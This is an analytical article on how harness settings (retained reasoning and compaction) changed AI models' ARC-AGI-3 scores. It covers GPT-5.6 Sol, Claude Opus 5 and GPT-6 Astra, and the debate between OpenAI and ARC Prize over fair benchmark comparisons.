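For GPT-5.6, passing on the ID is enough. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-5.6 models reuse reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older models use only the reasoning from the current turn. That default was new in July, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists it among the features introduced with GPT-5.6. In June, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* still described a conversation in which the API discards the reasoning after each step.

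Tool calls, in which a model sends a request to a program and waits for the result, were an exception. OpenAI already recommended passing the reasoning back between tool calls, so a harness that presented each game action as a tool call could have kept GPT-5.5's reasoning too. In an ordinary conversation, though, OpenAI's API treated that reasoning much as ARC Prize's harness did. The criticism of the harness is therefore stronger for Sol than for GPT-5.5, whose score of 0.4% Bigio and Sanders also mention.

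Once Sol kept its reasoning, OpenAI noticed that it learned more during a game and followed more coherent strategies. It also spent less time thinking before each move. Sol now has more to read, but the old reasoning comes back as input, so it has to write only what is new.

In an invented example, a model needs 3,000 tokens to work out what the objects in a game do and another 300 to choose a move. If it has to start over every time, it writes 3,300 tokens per move, or 165,000 over 50 moves. If it keeps its conclusions, it writes the 3,000 tokens once and then 300 per move, or 18,000 in total. A real model would also revise its theory as it played, but the example shows how better memory can reduce the amount of thinking.

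### Compaction

Retained reasoning shares the context window with the frames, so the window fills up faster. OpenAI set a limit of 175,000 tokens, which is enough for about 42 frames at one token per character. If Sol also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per move, it would reach the limit after 28 moves, and at 10,000 tokens per move, after 12. Both amounts are realistic, since OpenAI's documentation gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. With rolling truncation still in place, Sol could have lost its first moves even sooner than before.

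Compaction deals with this by condensing the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the developer sets a threshold in tokens. When the conversation crosses it, the server produces an encrypted item that carries forward the most important information and reasoning in fewer tokens. The server then removes older material from the context, and the model continues from the condensed version. The harness can keep sending new frames and IDs as before. The server repeats the process if the conversation crosses the threshold again.

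Rolling truncation, in contrast, removes messages purely by age, so it would have removed the frames that showed Opus 4.7 the mirror axis moving in ar25. Compaction could reduce those frames to a short statement that the axis can move, which takes almost no space to keep for the rest of the game.

Compaction also frees up more space than truncation, which removes just enough text to get back under the limit and so leaves the window nearly full for the rest of a long game. After compaction, the conversation is much shorter and takes a while to fill the window again. Bigio and Sanders write that a fuller window can slightly impair a model's performance.

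Compaction can still lose information, because what to keep has to be chosen before the game is over. According to a later version of OpenAI's guide, the model itself writes the summary. A wrong theory could stay in that summary after the frames that contradict it are gone. Developers can't check how often this happens, because they can't read the compaction item or the reasoning. In the Standard harness, Sol carries only ordinary text from one turn to the next, so anyone with the transcript can read all of it.

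### From 13.3% to 38.3%

With both settings on, Sol scored 2.9 times as high on the public games and produced about one sixth as many output tokens. The 25-point gain is equivalent to a little over six complete games.

OpenAI's example is cd82, the game about dipping a container in paint. On ARC Prize's leaderboard for this game, no frontier model had completed any level beyond the first. With OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels. The game isn't especially hard for people. ARC Prize reports that eight of eleven human testers finished it, although two never got past level 2.

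Because a first level counts for so little, this one game could account for nearly 4 of the 25 points. OpenAI picked it for a demonstration video, so it is probably one of the largest improvements in the set.

Opus 4.7 never combined the two actions it needed in cd82, and it failed too early for truncation to be the cause. Having to start over on every move may be part of the reason, since Sol got stuck in the same game with the Standard harness but finished it with its memory intact.

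Bigio and Sanders report that retained reasoning made Sol faster and more coherent, and that compaction then raised its score and reduced its output tokens. They give no score for either setting alone, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* likewise describes OpenAI's chart as comparing the official harness with a harness that used both settings.

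Separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction might not add up to the combined gain anyway, because each affects how useful the other is. Retained reasoning fills the context window, which makes compaction more useful. Without retained reasoning, compaction would have only the frames and Sol's visible notes to condense, and would miss any reasoning Sol hadn't written down.

OpenAI had previously measured much smaller gains from preserved reasoning. Coffey and Mital reported in 2025 that keeping GPT-5's reasoning in the API improved its performance by 5% on TAUBench, a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports that switching to the newer API improved performance by 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs.

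Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A model fixing a bug can reread the code, and a customer-service agent can reread the company's rules. ARC-AGI-3 provides no written rules, so a model that loses its conclusions has to work them out again from the frames.

The scoring formula also enlarges the gain. In a game with six levels, a model that completes the first two at human pace scores 14%, and one that completes the first four at that pace scores 48%, which is more than three times the score for twice as many levels. Sol's tripled score therefore doesn't mean that it completed three times as many levels.

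### The conditions of the run

Sol ran at max effort. It received each frame as text, along with the level it was on. OpenAI did not tell Sol how the benchmark would score it, and Sol could not see its score while playing.

Besides the two settings, OpenAI changed the limit on conversation length from ARC Prize's 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. Bigio and Sanders consider the two limits similar because most of the text consists of grids. Ordinary English takes roughly one token per four characters, so the new limit leaves somewhat more room for Sol's notes, but it also has to hold the private reasoning that the Standard harness threw away. This change alone is unlikely to explain much of the 25-point gain.

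Bigio and Sanders do not say how many times they ran each setup, whether they limited the time or number of actions, or what the runs cost. They also don't mention releasing the code for their harness.

Of these gaps, the action limit could affect the score most directly. Without ARC Prize's limit of five times the human action count, Sol could have finished a level very slowly and then scored on later levels it would otherwise never have reached. OpenAI describes its harness as an implementation of ARC Prize's, so it may well have kept the limit, but this isn't certain.

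The number of runs matters less. Completing one extra game by luck would add at most 4 points, so the whole gain would require about six lucky completions. A second run might score 34% or 42%, but a fall back to 13% would be surprising.

Other researchers could check this without OpenAI's code, though they would have to pay for the runs. OpenAI offers both settings to its API customers, the 25 games are public, and ARC Prize publishes the program it uses for its own tests.

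The missing cost figure would be useful because the sixfold drop in output tokens doesn't mean the run was six times cheaper. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers pay for all the earlier input tokens in a conversation on every request, even if they send only the ID of the previous response. At Sol's retail price of $5 per million input tokens, a 100,000-token conversation costs 50 cents per move before any discounts, while a 1,000-token response costs 3 cents.

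OpenAI gives a discount when the beginning of a conversation is the same as in an earlier request. Rolling truncation keeps changing the beginning once the window is full, so OpenAI's harness probably saved money on input as well. When ARC Prize tested the later model GPT-6 Astra both ways in September, the run with preserved reasoning and compaction cost $19,000, about a quarter less than the $26,000 run with the Standard harness.

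### The average human tester: 48%

Bigio and Sanders compare Sol's 38.3% with their estimate of 48% for the average human tester. By that measure, the new settings took Sol from about a quarter of the human average to about four fifths. The score looks low next to ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games.

The two human figures are consistent because a game counts as solvable if at least two players finish it. Only two of fourteen players finished the public game bp35, while all ten finished r11l.

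Bigio and Sanders don't show their calculation, but ARC Prize's data make the result plausible. ARC Prize released 342 recordings of people playing the public games, and the player completed every level in 145 of them (42%). One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the recordings and has a low completion rate. If each game counts equally, the average completion rate is 45%.

Some of the people who finished a game needed more actions than the median, which lowered their scores. If those who finished averaged 80%, they would contribute 36 points to the overall average, and the rest would have to average about 22% on the games they left unfinished. That is a modest requirement. In the ten-level game lf52, for example, four players failed only the last level, and completing the first nine is worth up to 82%.

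The 48% is an estimate for an average attempt at one game. No tester played all 25, because each session lasted only 90 minutes. Testers also had a time limit per game, while Sol could think at max effort before every move. So the estimate shows roughly how hard the games are for ordinary people, but it is too rough for a ten-point gap between Sol and the average tester to mean much.

### Should a test use the product's settings?

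Bigio and Sanders argue that a benchmark score reflects the model together with less visible choices about API settings, the harness and the prompt. OpenAI trains its models to reason with their earlier reasoning still available, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. When a conversation gets too long, those products summarise it. A test that removes both features measures Sol under conditions its users rarely encounter. They add that low scores on a public benchmark had surprised OpenAI before, and that in that case too it found a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

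OpenAI recommends that developers who want the best performance use the Responses API instead of Chat Completions, retain reasoning, and use compaction. It advises people who compare models to rely on tests with the same settings.

ARC Prize worries that people will build their own knowledge of the games into a harness, but that concern hardly applies here. Preserved reasoning was part of the Responses API in some form by 2025, before the benchmark came out, and OpenAI's guide to compaction uses a long coding task as its example. In a reply to the post, François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind.

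ARC Prize had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best general ideas from harness research would probably end up behind the model's API, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning. It also planned to test models through general-purpose APIs and accepted that companies might use their own tools behind them. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that description well, because a developer might once have had to build them and OpenAI now runs them on its own servers.

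The argument is weaker as a rule for comparing models. If every company chooses the settings that suit its products, a higher score may come from a better model or from better software around it, and buyers and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. That matters little to someone who will use the whole product, but more to ARC Prize, which set out to measure how well models handle unfamiliar problems.

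OpenAI only partly applied its own principle that a test should match the product. Besides a memory, Codex gives Sol the ability to run code and save files, and a test that fully matched the product would include those tools. Bigio and Sanders changed only two settings, which kept their test closer to ARC Prize's idea of a plain test than their argument required. The 25-point gain is therefore better evidence about memory than a run inside Codex would have been.

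## Whether 38.3% beats 30.2%

### Where the comparison came from

OpenAI's post does not mention Claude Opus 5. Its text and chart compare Sol only with itself. OpenAI comes closest to comparing Sol with other models when it says that no frontier model had got past the first level of cd82, the paint game. That would include Opus 5 if ARC Prize had already added its run to the leaderboard.

The explicit comparison appears in The Decoder's article, which attributes the claim to OpenAI in its headline and compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% in its first paragraph. The article credits "OpenAI" and "via X", so someone at OpenAI may have made the comparison in a post on X. Many readers would have made it anyway, since Opus 5 had taken the record from Sol only five days earlier.

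The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not used the official test environment, and it described both settings, but it left out that the 38.3% came from the public games. It gave 7.8% as Sol's score in the official harness, which is correct for the Semi-Private games but is the wrong starting point for OpenAI's result. Going from 7.8% to 38.3% looks like a fivefold gain, but on the public games alone, Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3%, a little less than threefold. Switching games accounts for 5.5 of the 30.5 points between 7.8% and 38.3%, and those 5.5 points have nothing to do with Sol's memory.

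OpenAI made this mistake easy to make. Near the top, its post gives Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score as 7.8% without saying that the figure comes from the Semi-Private games. It mentions the public set only later, with the 13.3% and 38.3% scores. A careful reader could still have noticed a problem, because the title claims a threefold improvement and three times 7.8% is about 23%, not 38.3%.

*OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home, correctly calculates a 188% increase from 13.3% to 38.3%. But it also mixes up the starting points. Earlier, it gives 7.8% as the score before OpenAI's changes, and it doesn't explain why there are two "before" scores. It doesn't mention the public set or Opus 5.

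The same mismatch can also favor Opus 5. Strands Agents compared Opus 5's 99.95% score inside its agent program with the model's official 30.16%, and attributed the difference to the program. Outside developers generally can't run the Semi-Private games, so the 99.95% almost certainly comes from the public ones.

### How the two runs differ

| | Sol's 38.3% | Opus 5's 30.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 25 public games | 55 Semi-Private games |
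| Harness | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| Reasoning effort | max | high |
| Tester | OpenAI | ARC Prize |
| Cost | not published | not in ARC Prize's write-up |
| Verified by ARC Prize | no | yes |

The two runs share only the benchmark and the scoring formula. The harness and the higher effort level favour Sol, but the effect of the different games is harder to judge.

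Even if both sets were equally hard, 25 games are a small sample. If a model either won each game outright or scored zero on it, the choice of games alone would typically move the difference between two scores like these by about 12 points. Models also get partial scores, which would lower that figure to perhaps 9 points. The 8.1-point gap between 38.3% and 30.2% would therefore be weak evidence that Sol plays better, even if everything else had been the same.

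### The scores that do match

ARC Prize tested both models on the 55 Semi-Private games with the same harness. Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder had cited both scores in its earlier article about Opus 5's record. The 22.4-point difference equals about 12 complete games, far too many to attribute to one lucky run. The only other known difference between the tests is that Sol ran at a higher reasoning effort setting.

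This pair shows that Opus 5 was much better than Sol in the Standard harness. It can't show which model is better when both keep their reasoning, and that was the point of OpenAI's experiment.

*Schema* collected the scores that ARC Prize had published for the public games by September 2026. The table below adds ARC Prize's public score for Opus 4.8. All the scores are from the Standard harness.

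| Model | Public games | Semi-Private games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | not published |
| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 30.2% |

*Schema* confirms that the rough 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models comes from the public games. It also credits ARC Prize for Sol's 13.3%, the same figure that OpenAI gives for the official harness. OpenAI either took its baseline from ARC Prize or got the same score in its own run. Either would make the reported gain more credible, because a badly configured baseline could have exaggerated it.

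On the public games, Fable 5 scored higher than Sol in the Standard harness, but Sol with OpenAI's two settings scored well above Fable 5 without comparable settings. *Schema* also reports its own tests in the plain harness, with Opus 4.8, Fable 5, and Sol at two effort levels. The four scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2%. The lowest was below every public-set score in the table for those three models, so results on these games seem to vary a good deal with the run or the effort level.

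The missing figure is Opus 5's public score. The Decoder reports that the full results and replays are available, so anyone could calculate it from them. The comparison would still favour Opus 5 in one respect. According to *Schema*, Sol's training data ends in February 2026, a month before the benchmark's launch, while Opus 5's ends in May, so Opus 5 could have seen discussions or recordings of the public games during training. Sol had less opportunity, although three games had been public since a preview in the summer of 2025.

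### Which set is harder?

In July, ARC Prize's stated position was that the public games were easier than the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, its launch paper, calls the public games "materially easier" and describes them as an introduction to the benchmark that emphasizes clarity and fun. The private games use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public set. In June, ARC Prize explained Opus 4.8's higher score on the public games the same way.

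The testing policy that was online in November states the reverse. ARC Prize counts the two scores as in good agreement there if they are within 15 points of each other. The wording is probably intentional, because ARC Prize also writes that it expects Semi-Private scores to be higher. Still, swapping one word would be an easy mistake, especially since the same list describes the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as easier.

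Another passage in the policy fits the old view better. To detect leaks, ARC Prize watches for a narrowing gap between public and Semi-Private scores. That makes sense if public scores start out higher, because leaked Semi-Private games would raise the lower score, but if Semi-Private scores are already higher, a leak would widen the gap. The passage covers all the benchmarks, and ARC Prize may have written it before ARC-AGI-3 existed.

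The most likely explanation is that ARC Prize changed its mind after testing stronger models. It tested GPT-6 Astra on both sets, and the policy describes the two harnesses it adopted for that model, so the foundation has edited the policy since that test. ARC Prize hasn't given this as the reason.

Both descriptions could be right for different models. Weak models get most of their points from early levels, and strong ones lose most of theirs on late levels. A set with easy early levels and very hard late ones would look easy from weak models' scores and hard from strong models'. There is some evidence that the public set has hard late levels. Stanford University's AIMS Lab analysed public-set results for five models on a dataset page also called *ARC-AGI-3*, and found that 66 of the 183 levels had not been reached by any evaluated model. But ARC Prize publishes only total scores for the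 Semi-Private games, so outsiders can't check whether their late levels are easier.

The human results suggest that the public games are about average in difficulty for people. ARC Prize says that "typically five or more" people finished each game in the benchmark. In the public set, the median is five, and two games, bp35 and sp80, were finished by only two people, the minimum. But "typically" is vague, so the public games could still be moderately easier or harder than average.

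The AI scores from before August mostly point the other way, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Opus 4.8's gap of 3.4 points is less than the value of one public game. Sol's gap of 5.5 points is less than the value of one and a half games, and the choice of games alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between two equally hard sets. Terra shows the same pattern, but all three models played the same 25 games, so one or two games that happen to suit language models would raise all three scores.

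So the public games were probably somewhat easier for models at the level of Opus 4.8 or Sol in the Standard harness. It is much less certain that they were also easier for Sol with its memory intact, because Sol was playing at a level where ARC Prize's later statement may apply.

### Converting 38.3% to the Semi-Private games

ARC Prize could settle much of this by running Sol with both settings on the Semi-Private games. *Schema*'s September table has a score of this kind for GPT-6 Astra but not for Sol. Without one, the best available method is to take a gap from the earlier results and apply it to the 38.3%:

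| Assumption | Sol's estimated Semi-Private score |
|---|---|
| Same ratio as Opus 4.8 (1.5 / 4.9) | 12% |
| Same ratio as Terra (0.8 / 2.3) | 13% |
| Same ratio as Sol in the Standard harness (7.8 / 13.3) | 22% |
| Same difference as Sol in the Standard harness (5.5 points) | 33% |
| Semi-Private score 15 points higher, the limit in ARC Prize's policy | 53% |

Dividing 38.3% by any of the three ratios puts Sol below Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's own ratio is the most natural choice, since it comes from the same model at the same effort level, and it gives 22%. But the two scores behind that ratio differ by 5.5 points, and subtracting 5.5 points from 38.3% gives 32.8%, slightly above Opus 5. The data give no reason to prefer dividing to subtracting.

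The ratios are especially doubtful because they can produce impossible scores. Opus 4.8's ratio would convert Opus 5's Semi-Private score of 30.2% into a public score of 99%. But models had finished only six of the public games by then, and even if Opus 5 had finished all six and reached the last level of the other 19, it could have scored at most about 86%. Sol's ratio would convert GPT-6 Astra's Semi-Private score of 99.9%, achieved with its provider's settings, into a public score of 170%. The ratio has to approach 1 as scores approach 100%, and it may already be much closer to 1 at 38% than it was at 13%.

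OpenAI's settings could also have a different effect on the Semi-Private games than on the public ones. They help most when a model would otherwise forget something it has understood. If Sol usually failed on the Semi-Private games because it never worked out the rules, keeping its reasoning would help less there. If it understood the rules but lost track of long plans, the gain could be as large or larger. In its analysis of the official run, ARC Prize found that Sol mostly understood the rules but lost track of long plans, which is a reason for some optimism about its Semi-Private score.

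An estimate anywhere from the low twenties to the high thirties seems reasonable, and Opus 5's 30.2% is near the middle of that range.

### What Opus 5 might have scored

All of these estimates compare an improved Sol with an Opus 5 that nobody had tried to improve. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 only at high effort. Its September test of Astra gives the best indication of what max effort might add. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort and 62.7% at max. The same 7.9-point gain would have taken Opus 5 to 38.1%, just below Sol's 38.3%. But Astra is a different company's model, and more effort didn't always help it. It scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none and only 17.5% at low.

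The harness could matter more. OpenAI gave Sol the memory features it was trained with, but ARC Prize did not run Opus 5 in a setup that Anthropic had chosen. Opus 5's score would have to rise 27% in relative terms to go from 30.2% to 38.3%, and Sol's score on the public games rose 188%.

However, Opus 5 may have had less to gain from keeping its reasoning between turns. The Decoder describes an unresolved dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If Opus 5 was already keeping some of its reasoning, its 30.2% includes part of the benefit, and the matched Semi-Private scores would overstate its lead over Sol.

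## ARC Prize's reply and its test of GPT-6 Astra under two setups

### Why ARC Prize restricted harnesses

ARC Prize set its rules for harnesses when it launched the benchmark, four months before OpenAI tested Sol with its own harness. According to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the official leaderboard should help the public see how close AI models are to human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize uses that term to mean the ability to deal with problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. A higher score that comes from preparing the system for these games is weak evidence of that ability.

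ARC Prize worries about two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when a developer trains a model on the public games, or designs a harness around them, and then reports a score on the same games. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for this type of game in general, such as training a model on thousands of artificial games in the same format or writing playing advice into a harness. Keeping games unpublished prevents task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting.

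ARC Prize believes domain-specific overfitting had already affected the first two versions of ARC-AGI. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or which colour each number in the grid stands for. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training, whether or not Google intended this.

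That example concerns training, which a rule about harnesses can't prevent. ARC Prize's evidence about harnesses includes the Duke harness's uneven results on tr87 and bp35. ARC Prize had hired the Duke team and others to build harnesses around three public games, and found similarly uneven results when it tried them on the whole public set. It concluded that such harnesses don't usefully measure progress towards general intelligence. Developers can still post results from their own harnesses on a separate community leaderboard.

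ARC Prize compares a model in its plain setup to a person who walks into its testing centre unprepared. This is a poor argument for discarding a model's reasoning, because the human testers, though they had no briefing or tools, could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Sol was therefore worse off than the human testers, even though ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for people and AI so that nobody benefits from extra information or context.

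### Chollet's reply to OpenAI

François Chollet's reply, which The Decoder added to its article, differs from the launch paper on what is allowed. He rules out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose API settings if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on.

Chollet also said that ARC Prize had "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about testing its models, especially about compaction. He welcomed the company "starting to figure out the answer". So ARC Prize knew before 29 July that long conversations were a problem for OpenAI's models, but had not agreed on a solution with OpenAI.

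Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company uses different settings, but he can accept this as long as the company clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize was more conservative in its own statement, defending the standard approach, which uses no provider-specific settings, as the way to keep comparisons fair.

The Decoder took Chollet's reply as a concession that the official test had disadvantaged Sol. That reading is reasonable, since he accepted the settings that tripled Sol's public score. But he did not say the 7.8% score was wrong, and ARC Prize has not withdrawn it.

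### Was OpenAI's harness allowed?

OpenAI's two settings pass Chollet's test because neither is specific to these games. A harness with instructions to try every action once and watch which block moves would fail the test, even without mentioning a particular game, because those instructions are advice about how to play ARC-AGI-3.

The launch paper is stricter. Taken literally, its definition of task-specific overfitting covers what Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI did. The definition includes any harness that someone with knowledge of the public games has "specifically configured" and then tested on those games. Bigio and Sanders watched Sol fail, looked for the cause, changed the harness and reported a score on the public set.

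Chollet's rule fits this case better because OpenAI had little room to tune anything. If it had tried twenty combinations of general settings and published the best result, that result would have been tuned to the public games, even though no individual setting was specific to them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tried other combinations, but the one it used is the obvious choice for a company that wants the test to match its products.

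OpenAI met only part of Chollet's condition for tolerating unequal settings. It described the settings but did not report what the run cost.

His rule will also be harder to apply in future. In July, OpenAI could point to uses for both settings that were unrelated to puzzle games. Now that companies know how much compaction matters on ARC-AGI-3, one of them could refine it on coloured-grid puzzles and then sell the improved version to every customer. Outsiders would have trouble finding out what the company had developed that version for.

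### The complaint about the older API

Chollet's reply did not settle whether ARC Prize had treated OpenAI and Anthropic equally in July. According to The Decoder, the complaint is that ARC Prize used an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Claude's API already offered. The complaint includes a claim about Sol and a claim about Claude, and the evidence for each is different.

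The claim about Sol is probably right. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, as the older Chat Completions API does, and OpenAI rebuilt the harness with the newer Responses API to keep that reasoning. This suggests that ARC Prize had not been using the Responses API, or at least not its memory features.

The claim about Claude is harder to check. It matters only if ARC Prize's harness used the extra features, for example by sending Claude's earlier reasoning back to it on each turn. The harness could have done this, because ARC Prize was able to read Opus 4.7's reasoning in its replay study. The documentation for ARC Prize's testing program lists separate model configurations for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so the program need not treat every company's model identically. The documentation also mentions separate fields for a model's output and its reasoning in the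 records of each action, but it doesn't specify whether Claude receives its earlier reasoning on the next turn.

ARC Prize's general descriptions suggest that the Standard harness doesn't preserve Claude's private reasoning. In September, ARC Prize described the harness as "the same minimal, provider-neutral interface" for all models, in which each model has to decide what to preserve in its visible notes. That description would be untrue for Claude if the harness also preserved its private reasoning. An undocumented difference between two configurations is still possible.

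Later scores make it more likely that Claude, too, had been losing its reasoning under the Standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from November, scored 81.2% with that harness. ARC Prize's results table lists the same model at 97.72%, which must be its score with the Provider Adapter harness. The adapter therefore recovered almost nine tenths of the points the model had been missing. If the Standard harness had already been keeping Claude's reasoning, the adapter could have added little besides compaction, though compaction alone might have produced the gain.

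Probably, then, neither Sol nor Opus 5 had access to its earlier private reasoning in July. If so, Opus 5's 22-point lead in the Standard harness came from an equal test, although losing that reasoning may have lowered Sol's score more if Sol wrote less in its visible replies.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

On 3 September 2026, five weeks after OpenAI's post, ARC Prize published scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. Gary Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reproduces the X post in which ARC Prize announced the scores and called the Provider Adapter harness "new". That harness uses retained reasoning and compaction, as OpenAI's did in July.

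ARC Prize ran Astra on the Semi-Private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
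| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's summary gives Astra's best score with each harness, 62.7% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. At max effort in both harnesses, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% and the cost fell by a third. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is less than the value of one game, so it is not evidence that Astra plays better at high effort than at max.

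Changing the effort level moved Astra's score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at max effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Remembering previous moves therefore helped Astra more than reasoning longer before each move.

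In the Standard harness, Astra cost the most with no reasoning effort, almost twice as much as at max effort. This is likely because ARC Prize pays for the whole conversation as input on every move. A model that plays badly needs more moves, and the extra input can cost more than the reduced reasoning saves.

All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. At retail prices, they cost about $358,500 in total. The run that scored 99.9% cost $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

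ARC Prize also reports that runs with the Provider Adapter were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. These figures come from the 167 combinations of game and effort level, out of 480 across the public and Semi-Private games, that Astra solved with both harnesses. They therefore cover roughly the third of the test that Astra could solve without the adapter, and the savings on the rest could be larger or smaller. The token reduction also isn't comparable with the sixfold reduction OpenAI reported for Sol, which counted only output tokens and wasn't limited to games Sol had solved.

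Astra earned its near-perfect score by both finishing the games and playing them efficiently. At max effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize still does not consider Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

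### What Astra's scores say about OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI blamed the harness on the basis of its own run on public games. The Astra test is stronger evidence because ARC Prize ran it, using games that OpenAI had not published results on or tuned a harness for. It shows that a strong model can lose more than a third of the available points in the Standard harness for reasons largely unrelated to its ability to work out the games.

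It also hints at how much each setting contributes, which OpenAI left out in July. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If setting reasoning effort to none does turn private reasoning off, most of the gain must have come from compaction or from some other difference between the harnesses that ARC Prize doesn't describe.

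Lost reasoning may explain why Astra scored only half as much at low effort as at none with the Standard harness. A model that does no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, Astra could do some of that work in private, and the harness would discard it. The dip disappears with the adapter, as one would expect if lost reasoning had caused it. ARC Prize has not published an explanation, and each score comes from a single run, but a difference of almost 18 points is too large to be explained by one or two lucky games.

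None of this shows what Sol would have scored on the Semi-Private games with the adapter. Applying Astra's gain at max effort to Sol's official 7.8% gives very different estimates depending on the method. Sol would score 12% if its score rose by the same factor, 44% if it rose by the same number of points, and 97% if it closed the same share of its gap to 100%.

The last figure is hard to believe, because Sol still missed more than 60 points on the public games after OpenAI restored its memory. Better memory helps a model that has already worked out something useful. Astra had worked out nearly all of these games, but the Standard harness kept it from using what it had learned. Sol must have missed its remaining points for other reasons, such as failing to find a rule or plan far enough ahead.

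Astra is also a newer model, and OpenAI had two more months to improve how its models use compaction. Part of Astra's gain may come from that work.

News coverage in September still repeated July's mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later issued a correction, saying that the benchmark supports comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Both scores come from the Standard harness, on the same 55 games at max effort. On this measure, the new model accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, and the new harness accounts for the other 37.

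OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), leads with the higher score and says Astra "saturates" the benchmark. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That matches Astra's score at max effort with the adapter, so OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six adapter runs. The switch added 1.3 points, far less than the gain from using the adapter instead of the Standard harness.

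### Reporting both scores

ARC Prize now intends to report results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness measures how models compare when given the same plain interface. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

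This differs considerably from the plan in the launch paper, which was to have a single official score without any special harness. The change is sensible because the difference between the two scores shows how much a model depends on the software around it.

The adapter scores still have the parity issue that Chollet described. OpenAI's compaction may work better than Google's or Anthropic's, which could account for a difference between two models' scores. The Standard harness is identical for every model, but it favors those that happen to put their reasoning in visible replies. Having both scores doesn't remove either problem, though a lead on both is strong evidence that a model is better.

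ARC Prize promises in its policy to label each result clearly with its harness. According to a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page, scores can come from either harness. But the foundation's table of results has only one column for ARC-AGI-3 and no harness labels. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, so readers who compare them will unknowingly compare scores from different harnesses. The leaderboard page also still has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude all of Astra's runs.

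### Scores since September

By early December, several models had come close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter. The table combines scores from ARC Prize and from Faisal's report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December:

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not published |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not published |
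| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the Standard harness.

Which company's model scores higher thus depends on the harness, much as it seemed to in July. Anthropic's model leads by about 11 points in the plain setup, equivalent to six complete games. OpenAI's model leads by just over 2 points, little more than one game, when each company's own memory features are on. The adapter scores are no longer much help in judging which model is better, because all the leading models are so close to 100%.

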